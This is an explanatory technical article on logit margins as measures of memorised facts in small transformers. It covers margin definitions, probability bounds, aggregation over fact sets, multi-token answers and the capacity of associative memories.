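# Logit margins as a measure of memorised facts in small transformers

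## Facts, lookup and logits in a small transformer

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. A large model asked what year George Washington was born will answer 1732. The date is not in the question, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) use this example in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* to describe language models as a sort of database. A logit margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a competing one. Researchers measure it, often in very small transformers trained on lists of invented facts, to learn whether a fact is stored, how securely, and which parts of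 the network supply it.

In the simplest version of the problem, a model takes two tokens as input and outputs one. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital_of, France), and train the model to output the object when given the subject and relation. Their smallest dataset has 15 entities and 3 relations. Each entity is the subject of each relation once, which gives 45 facts over a vocabulary of 18 tokens. The model is a cut-down GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model) with one attention head and, in most experiments, one layer.

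A list like this is a fact set, in which each key (here a subject with a relation) has exactly one correct value. Nichani and colleagues leave out pairs such as (France, city), where Paris and Toulouse would both be right. A margin between a right and a wrong answer would also make little sense for such pairs.

### From two tokens to eighteen logits

If each token's vector in this network has 8 numbers, the parameter formula that Basareh and colleagues give puts the whole model at 1,032 weights, 144 of them in the embedding table. Each row of the table is one token's vector, and the model first replaces "Paris" and "capital_of" with their rows. The rows start out random and change during training like every other weight.

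Each of the two positions now has a running vector, the residual stream, to which later parts of the network add their output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added since.

The model makes its prediction at the last position, which holds "capital_of". Before attention, the vector there depends only on the relation, so without attention the model could at best learn which answers are common after "capital_of". The attention head computes a query vector from the last position and a key vector from each of the two positions. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply entry by entry, then sum) and turns the two results into proportions that add up to 1, say 0.8 for Paris and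 0.2 for capital_of. It also computes a value vector from each position and averages the two in those proportions. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position, so the vector there now carries information about both the subject and the relation.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next. It multiplies the 8-number vector by a matrix to get 32 numbers (four times the width is usual), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 8 numbers, which it adds to the stream. The nonlinear function lets one of the 32 units be strongly active when Paris appears with capital_of and close to zero when either token is paired with a different one. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the MLP could only form weighted sums.

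This makes the MLP the natural place to look for stored facts, but they may be elsewhere. Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer with enough attention weights can reproduce a whole fact set without an MLP. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models in which the subject's embedding came to encode its answers for all the relations, while the MLP acted as a generic selector that picked out the answer for the queried relation. The phrase "stored in the weights" therefore has to include the embedding table.

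After the MLP, the last position holds the sum of three vectors: the embedding of "capital_of", the attention output and the MLP output. The unembedding matrix has one column for each of the 18 tokens. As *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out, a token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's column. Basareh and colleagues use the same table for embedding and unembedding, so in their model the column for "France" is also its embedding. Since the final vector is a sum, every logit splits into three parts, one from each vector, which lets researchers trace a margin back to components. GPT-2, however, normalises the final vector before the unembedding, so the split is exact only if one holds that rescaling fixed.

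The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{\ell_w}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Here $\ell_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If France has a logit of 4, Peru 2.5 and the remaining sixteen tokens 0, then France gets a probability of about 66%, Peru about 15%, and the others a little over 1% each. Adding 10 to all eighteen logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

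Training starts from random weights, so the model's answers are mostly wrong at first. An optimiser then changes the weights in small steps to raise the probabilities of the correct answers. Basareh and colleagues use all the facts in every step and allow up to 40,000 steps. They count a fact as memorised if the correct object is the model's most probable output for its subject and relation, and a fact set as memorised if every fact in it is.

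### Why the answers are random

Facts about the real world have patterns, and a model can use them instead of storing every fact. Two datasets in the same study contain such patterns. In one, every relation is symmetric, so if Ana is a sibling of Ben, then Ben is a sibling of Ana. A model that has learned the symmetry needs to store only half of the facts. In the other, one relation is the composition of two others, just as a mother's mother is a grandmother. From 360 facts upwards, well-tuned models memorised both datasets at a smaller width than random data of the same size, which is good evidence that they used the patterns.

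For the main experiments, Basareh and colleagues therefore draw each object at random from the list of entities. The object for (Paris, capital_of) may be Lima, or Paris itself. No fact can be worked out from the others, and guessing at random among the 15 entities would get 3 of the 45 right on average, so a model that gets all 45 right has stored them. Because the answers are random, a model can't learn anything about unseen pairs, so researchers test these models on the pairs they were trained on, which would be a mistake in most of machine learning.

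Random draws leave some accidental structure, and how much depends on how researchers build the fact set. Fifteen draws from fifteen names will almost always repeat a few, so a model that learned only the most common answer for each relation would do better than chance without storing anything about a subject. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified attention model goes through such a stage during training, when its output depends on the relation but not the subject. Ravfogel and colleagues remove the repeats by using random bijections, where each relation uses each answer exactly once, so knowing only the relation doesn't help predict the answer.

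The pool of possible answers can also affect how hard a given margin is to reach. In Nichani and colleagues' task, each relation has its own answers (presidents for one, capitals for another), so identifying the relation rules out most of the vocabulary. In the 45-fact example, all relations share one pool, so the correct answer must also have a higher logit than the same subject's answers under other relations.

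### What small models offer

A large part of this setup's appeal is that the researcher wrote the training set and so knows how often each fact appears in it. In the 45-fact example, each fact appears exactly once per step. Researchers often can't get such counts for public language models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) wanted to relate the recall of world capitals in 31 models to how often each country had appeared in training. Some of the training data is private, so they used a general word-frequency list instead, and they acknowledge that it may not match the models' training data.

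Retraining a small transformer also takes little compute. For each result, Basareh and colleagues tried 60 combinations of training settings under each of two learning-rate schedules, with three random starts per combination. This search guards against mistaking a badly tuned run for a model that is too small, but it would take too much compute with a large language model.

One can multiply out the small transformer's thousand or so weights and read them as tables. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers for this reason, at a time when GPT-3 had 96. But they left out the MLP because they had had much less success in understanding it, and they called the omission a major weakness. It is a serious one for anyone studying stored facts, since a one-layer model with an MLP may not be fully legible despite its size.

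These simplifications make the task unlike ordinary language. A model that receives (Paris, capital_of) as two tokens never has to find the subject in a sentence or handle a rephrased question. Nichani and colleagues make the task slightly more realistic by hiding the two tokens among noise tokens, which the attention heads must learn to filter out. The results still concern storage, so they apply to factual recall in a chatbot only to the extent that storage is the difficult part.

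### Three sources of a correct answer

Outside such a controlled setting, a model can get a right answer in more than one way. We are interested here in learned lookup, where the model produces the answer from an association that training stored in its weights, as when it is given Paris and capital_of and produces France.

The model may instead copy the answer from the prompt, which is in-context retrieval. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) makes the same distinction, using the terms "in-weights" and "in-context" learning. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) sets the two against each other by giving a model the false statement that the capital of Poland is London and then asking it for the capital of Poland. The model is using its weights if it answers "Warsaw" and the prompt if it answers "London".

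It would be rash to conclude from "London" that the model has no record of Warsaw. When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewording the question alone moved the share of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points, with the weights and the false statement unchanged. The two-token example nearly excludes copying, since the prompt contains no answer. (Nearly, because a random draw sometimes makes the subject its own object.)

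The remaining source is a rule. A model given the tokens "3" and "plus_4" can output "7" by adding, even if that pair never appeared in training. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, give the example of English verbs, where "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be memorised. In their mathematical model, which uses simpler networks than transformers, a fixed rule sets some of the training labels and a coin toss sets the others. The learner isn't told which labels are which, but the researchers know, and they test recall on the coin-toss examples from training and the rule on new inputs.

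These distinctions are about where the information comes from and do not imply that the network has a separate part for each. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the components that language models used to produce memorised wrong labels and to generalise correctly on a reasoning task. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the components for generalising appeared to be a subset of those for memorising. If this holds more widely, finding which components were active is not enough to identify a stored fact.

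### Behaviour, internals and the limits of accuracy

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines behavioural study as the study of a model as a black box, through pairs of an input and the resulting output on a finite test set. A logit margin is behavioural under this definition, as long as the output includes the logits and not just the chosen token. Mechanistic study examines the activations (the intermediate vectors, such as the state of the residual stream after attention) and the weights that produce them. Splitting the margin into the parts that attention and the MLP contribute requires access to these internals.

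The most familiar behavioural measure is top-answer accuracy, the share of facts for which the correct answer has the highest logit. It is the right measure for deciding whether a model has reproduced its fact set, but it doesn't show how far the correct answer's logit is above the others. For a fact whose correct answer is France, one copy of the 45-fact model might give France a logit of 4 and Peru 3.9, while another gives France 9 and Peru 2. If both copies get the remaining facts right, both score 100%, although a slight change to the weights could make the first copy's answer wrong and would hardly affect the second's.

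Basareh and colleagues accepted a run only after it had held 100% accuracy for 50 consecutive steps. In their experiments, 2.9% of one-layer runs and 10.3% of eight-layer runs reached 100% and then fell below it. Small logit margins on a few facts would explain these drops, but so would optimiser steps large enough to overturn a large margin. Accuracy records alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

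## How the margin is defined

Researchers differ on what to subtract from the correct answer's logit, and their choices can give very different margins for the same fact in the same model. In the formulas below, $\ell_c$ is the logit of the correct answer $c$, $\ell_j$ is the logit of a wrong answer $j$, and all logarithms are natural.

### The choice of competitor

The simplest option is to pick one wrong answer in advance, which gives the named-competitor margin:

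$$m_j = \ell_c - \ell_j$$

Interpretability researchers usually call the margin the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and subtract the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris". Rome is the answer to a paired prompt about the Colosseum. If part of the network raises the logits of all city names equally, the increase cancels, so the difference reflects only what separates Paris from Rome.

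In the 45-fact example, a useful competitor for France is the answer that Paris has under a different relation. A model that ignored the relation would produce the same logits for both prompts, so if each answer has the higher logit on its own prompt, the model must be using the relation.

A model can have a positive named-competitor margin and still get the fact wrong, because a token other than the named competitor can have the highest logit. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, answered only 49% of Zhang and Nanda's factual prompts correctly. On the rest, the token with the highest logit was not necessarily the competitor they had named.

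The strongest-competitor margin avoids this problem by subtracting whichever wrong logit is highest:

$$m = \ell_c - \max_{j \neq c} \ell_j$$

The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among all other tokens, so it is positive exactly when the correct answer ranks first. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, call it the truth margin. They studied models that answer questions about images, and computed the margin after every layer by applying the unembedding to the residual stream at that layer. The strongest competitor can change between layers or during training, so margins measured at different points may compare the correct answer with different tokens.

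The log-odds margin sets the correct answer against all the wrong ones together:

$$L = \ell_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j} = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The two expressions are equal because the softmax divides every $e^{\ell}$ by the same total, which cancels in $p/(1-p)$. The margin is positive when the correct answer is more probable than all the others combined. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used log-odds to study Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, when a prompt asks for a fact but forbids the word that answers it. Forbidding the correct word lowered its log-odds by 3.055 on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. The paper uses base-10 logarithms, so the drop is about 7.0 in the natural units used here, or a factor of more than 1,000 in the odds.

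Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 6 and four wrong answers have logits of 4, 3.9, 3.8 and 0. The softmax gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73.

| Margin | Calculation | Value | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named competitor (the last one) | 6 − 0 | 6 | 403 to 1 |
| Strongest competitor | 6 − 4 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Log-odds | 6 − log(e⁴ + e³·⁹ + e³·⁸ + e⁰) | 0.99 | 2.7 to 1 |

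A researcher who measured the margin against the last competitor would conclude that the fact is very secure, although the model gives the correct answer a probability of less than three quarters. The strongest-competitor margin is much smaller, but unlike the log-odds margin, it leaves out the answers with logits of 3.9 and 3.8, which are nearly as strong as the one at 4.

The choice of margin can change which of two facts looks more secure. If a second fact's correct answer also has a logit of 6, with one wrong answer at 4.2 and three at 0, its strongest-competitor margin is 1.8, slightly below the first fact's 2. But its log-odds margin is 1.76, which is higher than the first fact's, and its correct answer has a probability of 0.85.

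The two margins can differ in sign. If France has a logit of 4, Peru 3.9 and the other sixteen tokens of the small model 0, France leads by 0.1, so the model gets the fact right. But France's probability is about 0.45, which makes the log-odds margin −0.18. The model would answer France every time if it always output its top token, but would answer something else more than half the time if it sampled from its probabilities.

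The strongest-competitor margin is the natural choice for deciding whether a model has reproduced a fact. The margin against a named competitor suits a narrower comparison, such as whether the model distinguishes two relations, and log-odds are better when the probability of the answer matters.

### The gap between the top two logits

LogitGap is a similar quantity, but it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) defines it as the highest logit minus the second-highest. In the worked example, LogitGap is 2, the same as the strongest-competitor margin, because the top answer is correct.

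If the answer with a logit of 4 were the correct one instead, the strongest-competitor margin would be −2 and the log-odds margin −2.21, but the top-two gap would still be 2. If the correct answer were the one at 0, the strongest-competitor margin would be −6 and the gap would again be 2. The gap measures how strongly the model favours its top answer over the next, regardless of whether the top answer is correct.

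The gap between the top two tokens is a reasonable measure of what Kong and colleagues wanted to know, which was how sharply individual attention heads and MLPs favour a single token. On a task about choosing the right name, the median gap was 2.12 for components of the language model Qwen2.5 and 0.49 for components of DiffuLLaMA, a version of Llama-2 retrained to fill in masked words. But the gap doesn't take into account which token is correct. In an arithmetic task, one of DiffuLLaMA's MLPs gave about 94% of its probability to the token "sierp", which has no visible connection to arithmetic, and less than 5% to the next token. A researcher who wrote the fact set knows every correct answer, and so has little reason to use a score that ignores them.

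### From the margin to a probability

To see how margins determine the probability, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{\ell_c}$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-m_j}}$$

The probability therefore depends on the margin over every wrong answer. Someone who knows only the strongest-competitor margin $m$ can still put limits on it. With $V$ candidates there are $V-1$ wrong answers. Each contributes at most $e^{-m}$ to the sum, and the strongest contributes exactly that, so the sum lies between $e^{-m}$ and $(V-1)e^{-m}$. Hence

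$$\frac{1}{1+(V-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The probability is at the lower limit when all the wrong answers are tied, and it approaches the upper limit when all but one of them have very low logits. The worked example has five candidates and a margin of 2, so the limits are 0.65 and 0.88, and the actual probability is 0.73.

The upper limit does not depend on the number of candidates, but the lower one falls quickly as candidates are added:

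| Strongest-competitor margin | Lowest p, V = 5 | Lowest p, V = 18 | Lowest p, V = 1,000 | Upper limit, any V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 30% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 13% | 99.3% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.9% | 96% | 99.995% |

With 1,000 candidates and a margin of 2, the probability could be anywhere from below 1% to close to 88%. To guarantee a probability above one half with $V$ candidates, the margin must exceed $\log(V-1)$, which is 1.4 for five candidates, 2.8 for eighteen and 6.9 for a thousand. Comparing strongest-competitor margins between models with different vocabularies is therefore risky.

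An exact tie among 999 wrong answers is an extreme case, but many of them could plausibly end up with similar logits, because with random facts nothing in the training data makes one wrong answer better than another for a given key. The actual probability may then be nearer the lower limit than the upper.

Taking the log-odds of the limits gives a simpler version:

$$m - \log(V-1) \;\le\; L \;\le\; m$$

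The difference $m - L$ is the logarithm of an effective number of competitors. In the worked example it is 1.01, the logarithm of 2.74, so the four wrong answers together have as much probability as 2.74 answers would if each had a logit of 4.

The margin depends on which tokens count as candidates. Three of the 45-fact model's eighteen tokens are relation names, which are never correct answers. Excluding them always raises the log-odds margin and never lowers the strongest-competitor margin. The model can still output them, though, so a researcher who wants to know what it will answer needs to include all eighteen.

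### From the log-odds margin to the loss

Models of this kind usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for one fact is $-\log p$. Solving the definition of the log-odds margin for $p$ gives $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$, and therefore

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{-L}\right)$$

The worked example has a loss of 0.32. When the margin is far below zero, the loss is close to $-L$, so a margin of −5 gives a loss of about 5. When the margin is well above zero, the loss is close to $e^{-L}$, which is about 0.007 at a margin of 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Doubling the margin from 5 to 10 is therefore a large change in the logits but reduces the loss by only about 0.007.

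The slope of this curve is $-(1-p)$. Early in training, when $p$ is small, a small increase in the log-odds margin lowers the loss by nearly the same amount. At $p = 0.99$, the same increase lowers the loss by only a hundredth as much. The slope never reaches zero, so an optimiser can keep lowering the loss by increasing margins long after every answer is correct. The size of a margin may therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on what the model can store.

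A loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, guarantees that the model gets a fact right, because the log-odds margin is then positive and no single competitor can be ahead. The model can also be right at a higher loss, as in the example where France leads Peru by 0.1 and the loss is 0.79.

### What moves a margin

Adding the same constant $a$ to every logit changes none of the three margins. In the first two, $a$ appears in both terms and cancels. In the log-odds margin it comes out of the sum as a factor of $e^a$, which the logarithm turns back into $a$:

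$$(\ell_c + a) - \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j + a} = (\ell_c + a) - \Big(a + \log \sum_{j \neq c} e^{\ell_j}\Big) = L$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves margins unchanged, although multiplying every logit by a constant does change them. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, so a correct answer with a logit of 12 in one model is not necessarily more secure than one with a logit of 6 in another. They also note that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts the same quantity from both logits, so a researcher who can see only log-probabilities can still compute a margin.

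A margin can change because the correct logit changes or because a competing logit does. In the worked example, suppose the margin over the competitor at 4 rises from 2 to 3. If the correct logit rises from 6 to 7, the log-odds margin rises by exactly 1, as Wang and colleagues prove for any such increase, and the probability rises from 0.73 to 0.88. If the competitor falls from 4 to 3 instead, the answer at 3.9 becomes the strongest competitor, so the strongest-competitor margin rises only to 2.1. The log-odds margin rises to 1.25 and the probability to 0.78. The named-competitor margin is 3 in both cases.

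Heimersheim and Nanda warn particularly about cases where the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer. Damage that brings all the logits closer together then lowers the wrong answer's logit and so raises the margin, though the model has recovered nothing about the fact. They advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

Raw logits are hard to use for this check because their baseline is arbitrary. Raising the correct answer's logit by 1 has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as lowering every other logit by 1, so whether the correct answer rose or the others fell depends on the reference point. Log-probabilities avoid this problem. One can also subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before and after the change, then measure how each answer's logit moved relative to that average.

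### From one fact to a fact set

A fact set has as many margins as it has facts, and researchers need some way to combine them. If $m_i$ is the strongest-competitor margin of fact $i$ and there are $N$ facts, the usual summaries are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i m_i, \qquad \text{share positive} = \frac{\#\{i : m_i > 0\}}{N}$$

The share of facts with positive margins equals top-answer accuracy if a tie for first place counts as a failure. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, count a fact set as stored when its minimum margin is positive. This is equivalent to 100% accuracy, but the minimum margin also measures how close the weakest fact is to failing.

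These summaries can disagree about which model is better. For example, one model trained on the 45 facts might have a margin of 8 on 44 of them and −1 on the last, while another has a margin of 0.5 on all 45. The first model has the higher mean margin, 7.8 compared with 0.5, but it gets a fact wrong, and only the second model stores the set under Garcia and colleagues' definition.

The mean margin can hide a failure because a very large margin on one fact can offset a negative margin on another. Average loss is less likely to hide such a failure. If the first model's numbers were log-odds margins, its one wrong fact out of 45 would account for about 99% of the total loss.

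The minimum margin depends on a single fact, so the lowest of 1,000 margins will usually be below the lowest of 45, even if both sets come from the same distribution. A lower minimum on a larger fact set is therefore weak evidence that each fact has become less secure. Also reporting a low percentile, such as the margin that 95% of the facts exceed, would help to distinguish one fact with an unusually low margin from a general decline.

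Researchers should report which margin they aggregated. A log-odds margin is positive only when the correct answer has a probability above one half, so the share of facts with a positive margin can be well below accuracy. If the margin compares the correct answer with a single named wrong answer, the share can be higher than accuracy, because the correct answer may score higher than that one but not all the others.

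### Answers with several acceptable tokens

Invented fact sets usually give each answer its own token, but in ordinary vocabularies several tokens can express the same answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt for which Llama-2's top four tokens are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis". If their logits were 8, 7.5, 7 and 4, the strongest-competitor margin of "Football" would be only 0.5, because its nearest competitor is another word for the same sport. Its margin over "Tennis", the nearest wrong answer, would be 4.

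Mann and colleagues compute the margin separately for each accepted answer and keep the largest. Taken literally, their formula still counts the other accepted answers as competitors, so the result here would be 0.5, which has the right sign but a misleading size. Excluding all accepted answers from the competitors would fix this and give a margin of 4.

Another solution is to pool the tokens. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, measures a language model's moral judgements by comparing a set of four approving tokens ("Acceptable", "Yes" and their lower-case forms) with four disapproving ones. For a set $A$ of accepted tokens and a set $U$ of wrong ones, the margin is

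$$m_{A,U} = \log \sum_{t \in A} e^{\ell_t} - \log \sum_{t \in U} e^{\ell_t}$$

Shi writes the formula with probabilities in place of $e^{\ell_t}$, which gives the same result because the softmax total cancels. If football's three tokens form $A$ and "Tennis" alone forms $U$, the margin is 4.7. Tokens outside both sets don't affect the margin, so it could be large even when the model gives them most of its probability. Putting every token outside $A$ into $U$ removes this risk and gives the log-odds margin of $A$. Wang and colleagues do this when they count any upper- or lower-case variant of the answer as correct.

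Pooling logits by summing their exponentials favours the larger set of tokens. If all logits were equal, four accepted tokens against one wrong token would give a margin of $\log 4$, or about 1.4, even if the model had learned nothing. Kong and colleagues correct for set size in a related measure by averaging the exponentials instead. Averaging makes sense for comparing how strongly a typical token in each group scores. The sum seems better for factual recall, because the model is right if it produces any of the accepted tokens, but the margin expected from equal logits should then be reported with the result.

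### Answers longer than one token

An answer such as "New York" takes at least two tokens in many vocabularies, and the model produces them one at a time. Mann and colleagues use only the first content token of the answer, skipping any leading space. This takes little compute and is often adequate, but it fails when the correct answer and its competitor share that token. "New York" and "New Delhi" both start with "New", so the margin between them is zero regardless of what the model has stored.

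A margin computed from the first token alone can have the wrong sign. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Boston" 0.35, and after "New" it gives "York" a probability of 0.5. The first-token margin of New York over Boston is $\log(0.6/0.35)$, or 0.54. But the whole answer "New York" has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so its margin over Boston is $\log(0.30/0.35)$, or −0.15.

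The named-competitor margin extends to whole answers if one adds up log-probabilities. For a correct answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and a competitor with tokens $b_1, \dots, b_k$, it becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p(b_t \mid b_{<t})$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Adding up raw logits instead would be a mistake. Once the two answers diverge, the model is reading different text for each, and the arbitrary baselines of those logits no longer cancel.

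Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by another number below 1. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens reduces this penalty, but the margin is then no longer the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Later tokens may also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to the fact. After "New", a model may predict "York" because the two words often occur together, so including the second token can raise the average even if the model has stored nothing more about the fact.

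Computing a strongest-competitor margin over whole answers would require finding the highest-scoring wrong sequence among an enormous number of them. To check only whether the model reproduces the answer, a researcher can instead compute the strongest-competitor margin at each token, with the correct earlier tokens in place, and take the smallest. If the smallest margin is positive, a model that always outputs its top token will produce the whole answer.

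## Theory: what sets the margin of a stored fact

A transformer keeps all its facts in the same weights, so a weight change that stores one fact also changes the logits for others. Theorists study this interference using an associative memory, a matrix that returns a value vector when multiplied by a key vector. In the 45-fact model, the key would be the vector at the last position after attention, which carries information about both Paris and capital_of, and the value would be the unembedding column for France.

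### A matrix as a sum of facts

To store one fact, multiply every entry of its value vector $v$ by every entry of its key vector $k$. The result is a matrix, written $v k^\top$. Multiplying this matrix by $k$ gives $v$ times $k \cdot k$, which is exactly $v$ if the key has length 1. To store $F$ facts, add up their matrices:

$$W = \sum_{t=1}^{F} v_t k_t^\top, \qquad W k_i = \sum_{t=1}^{F} v_t\,(k_t \cdot k_i)$$

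Here $v_t$ is the value that belongs to key $k_t$. Querying with key $k_i$ returns every stored value, each weighted by the dot product between its key and the query.

The logit of a candidate answer is the dot product of this output with the candidate's value vector. Let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the margin of fact $i$ over a competing value $v_j$. Subtracting one logit from the other and separating the term for fact $i$ from the rest gives

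$$\gamma_{ij} = \underbrace{(v_i - v_j)\cdot v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t \neq i} (v_i - v_j)\cdot v_t\,(k_t \cdot k_i)}_{\text{cross-talk}}$$

The signal comes from the queried fact and the cross-talk from all the other facts in the matrix.

Two facts in two dimensions are enough to see both. Let the first have key (1, 0) and value (1, 0), and the second key (0.6, 0.8) and value (0, 1). Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is 0.6. The sum of the two products is

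$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first key produces the output (1, 0.6), so the correct value has a logit of 1, the other value has a logit of 0.6, and the margin is 0.4. The formula splits this margin into signal and cross-talk. The difference between the values is (1, −1). Its dot product with the correct value is 1, so the signal is 1. Its dot product with the other value is −1, and multiplying this by the key overlap of 0.6 gives a cross-talk of −0.6.

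Cross-talk can also raise a margin. Suppose a third fact has the key (0.6, −0.8), which also overlaps with the first key by 0.6. If its value is (1, 0), it raises the first fact's margin from 0.4 to 1. If its value is (0, 1), the margin falls to −0.2 and the memory returns the wrong value for the first fact, even though that fact's own key and value have not changed.

### Errors in the query

In a transformer, the query reaching the memory rarely matches the key exactly, because attention mixes in a little of the other tokens. In the earlier memory with two facts, adding 0.5 to the second coordinate of the first key gives the query (1, 0.5). The output is then (1, 1), a tie, which reduces the margin to zero. Subtracting 0.5 instead raises the margin to 0.8. The effect of an error therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. The nearest query that produces a tie is about 0.45 away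 from the key.

Garcia and colleagues define an attention noise ceiling, the largest distance between a stored key and any query that attention can deliver for it. They prove that a transformer block can use a memory whose minimum margin exceeds a fixed positive constant, provided the ceiling is small enough relative to that constant. A minimum margin barely above zero may not be enough when keys are noisy, though it is enough when they are exact.

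But a larger margin doesn't always mean more tolerance. The matrix

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

returns exactly (1, 0) for the first key and exactly (0, 1) for the second. Both facts now have a margin of 1, with no interference at all. Yet the query (1, 0.5) still produces a tie. For every possible query, the difference between the two logits is 2.5 times what it was under $W$, so the two matrices always give the same answer. To compare how secure a fact is under different weights, one has to divide its margin by something that grows with the weights, such as how fast the margin changes as the query moves.

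### More facts than dimensions

Keys at right angles have no overlap and cause no cross-talk, but a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ of them. Nichani and colleagues showed in 2024 that random embeddings can store far more than $d$ facts. Two random vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125, with either sign. Each cross-talk term in a competitor's logit is the product of a key overlap and a value overlap, so its size is about 1/64. Because the signs are random, $F$ such terms mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{F}/d$. With 350 facts in 64 dimensions, that is 0.29, compared with a signal of 1.

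Nichani and colleagues prove that the plain sum $W$ stores every fact with high probability if $d^2$ exceeds $F$ times a power of $\log F$. The capacity is therefore close to the number of weights, $d^2$, whereas orthogonal embeddings would allow only $d$ facts. They prove a similar result for an MLP with $m$ hidden units, whose capacity grows roughly with $md$.

These theorems assume that the embeddings are random and fixed, and that each value belongs to only one key. If keys can share values, the linear memory's capacity may fall to about $d$. The weights come from a formula, but for the linear memory, one step of gradient descent on a simple correlation loss produces the same sum. Real training takes many steps on a different loss, so its weights could be better or worse.

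In the one-layer transformer that Nichani and colleagues build without an MLP, the margin instead comes from summing the outputs of attention heads. Given France and "capital", one head adds the vectors of all the answers for France (its president, its capital), and another adds the vectors of all capitals. Paris is in both groups and gets a logit of about 2, while every other answer gets 1 or 0, so the margin is 1 before any cross-talk. This margin could disappear in the 45-fact example, where relations share answers, because another of the subject's answers could also be an answer under the queried relation and would tie with the correct one.

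### The limit for a linear memory

A power of $\log F$ leaves a wide gap between what the plain sum is sure to store and what the best matrix could. Two papers closed it this year. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, consider any $d \times d$ matrix, chosen with full knowledge of the facts, and require every correct answer to have the highest logit. With random Gaussian embeddings and one value per key, they prove that the limit is

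$$\frac{F \log F}{d^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

As $F$ and $d$ grow, a suitable matrix almost certainly exists if the ratio stays below one half by a fixed amount, and almost certainly doesn't if it stays above by a fixed amount. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, write the same limit as $p \log p/d^2 = 1/2$, where $p$ is the number of facts. They derived it from an easier version of the problem, in which each key has its own set of wrong answers, and argued that the two versions have the same capacity.

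The threshold contains a logarithm because the correct logit must exceed the highest of the $F$ competing logits. The highest of $F$ random draws from a normal distribution is typically about $\sqrt{2 \log F}$ standard deviations above the mean. Each competitor's logit has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{F}/d$, so the highest is near $\sqrt{2F \log F}/d$. Setting this equal to the signal of 1 gives the threshold $d^2 = 2F \log F$.

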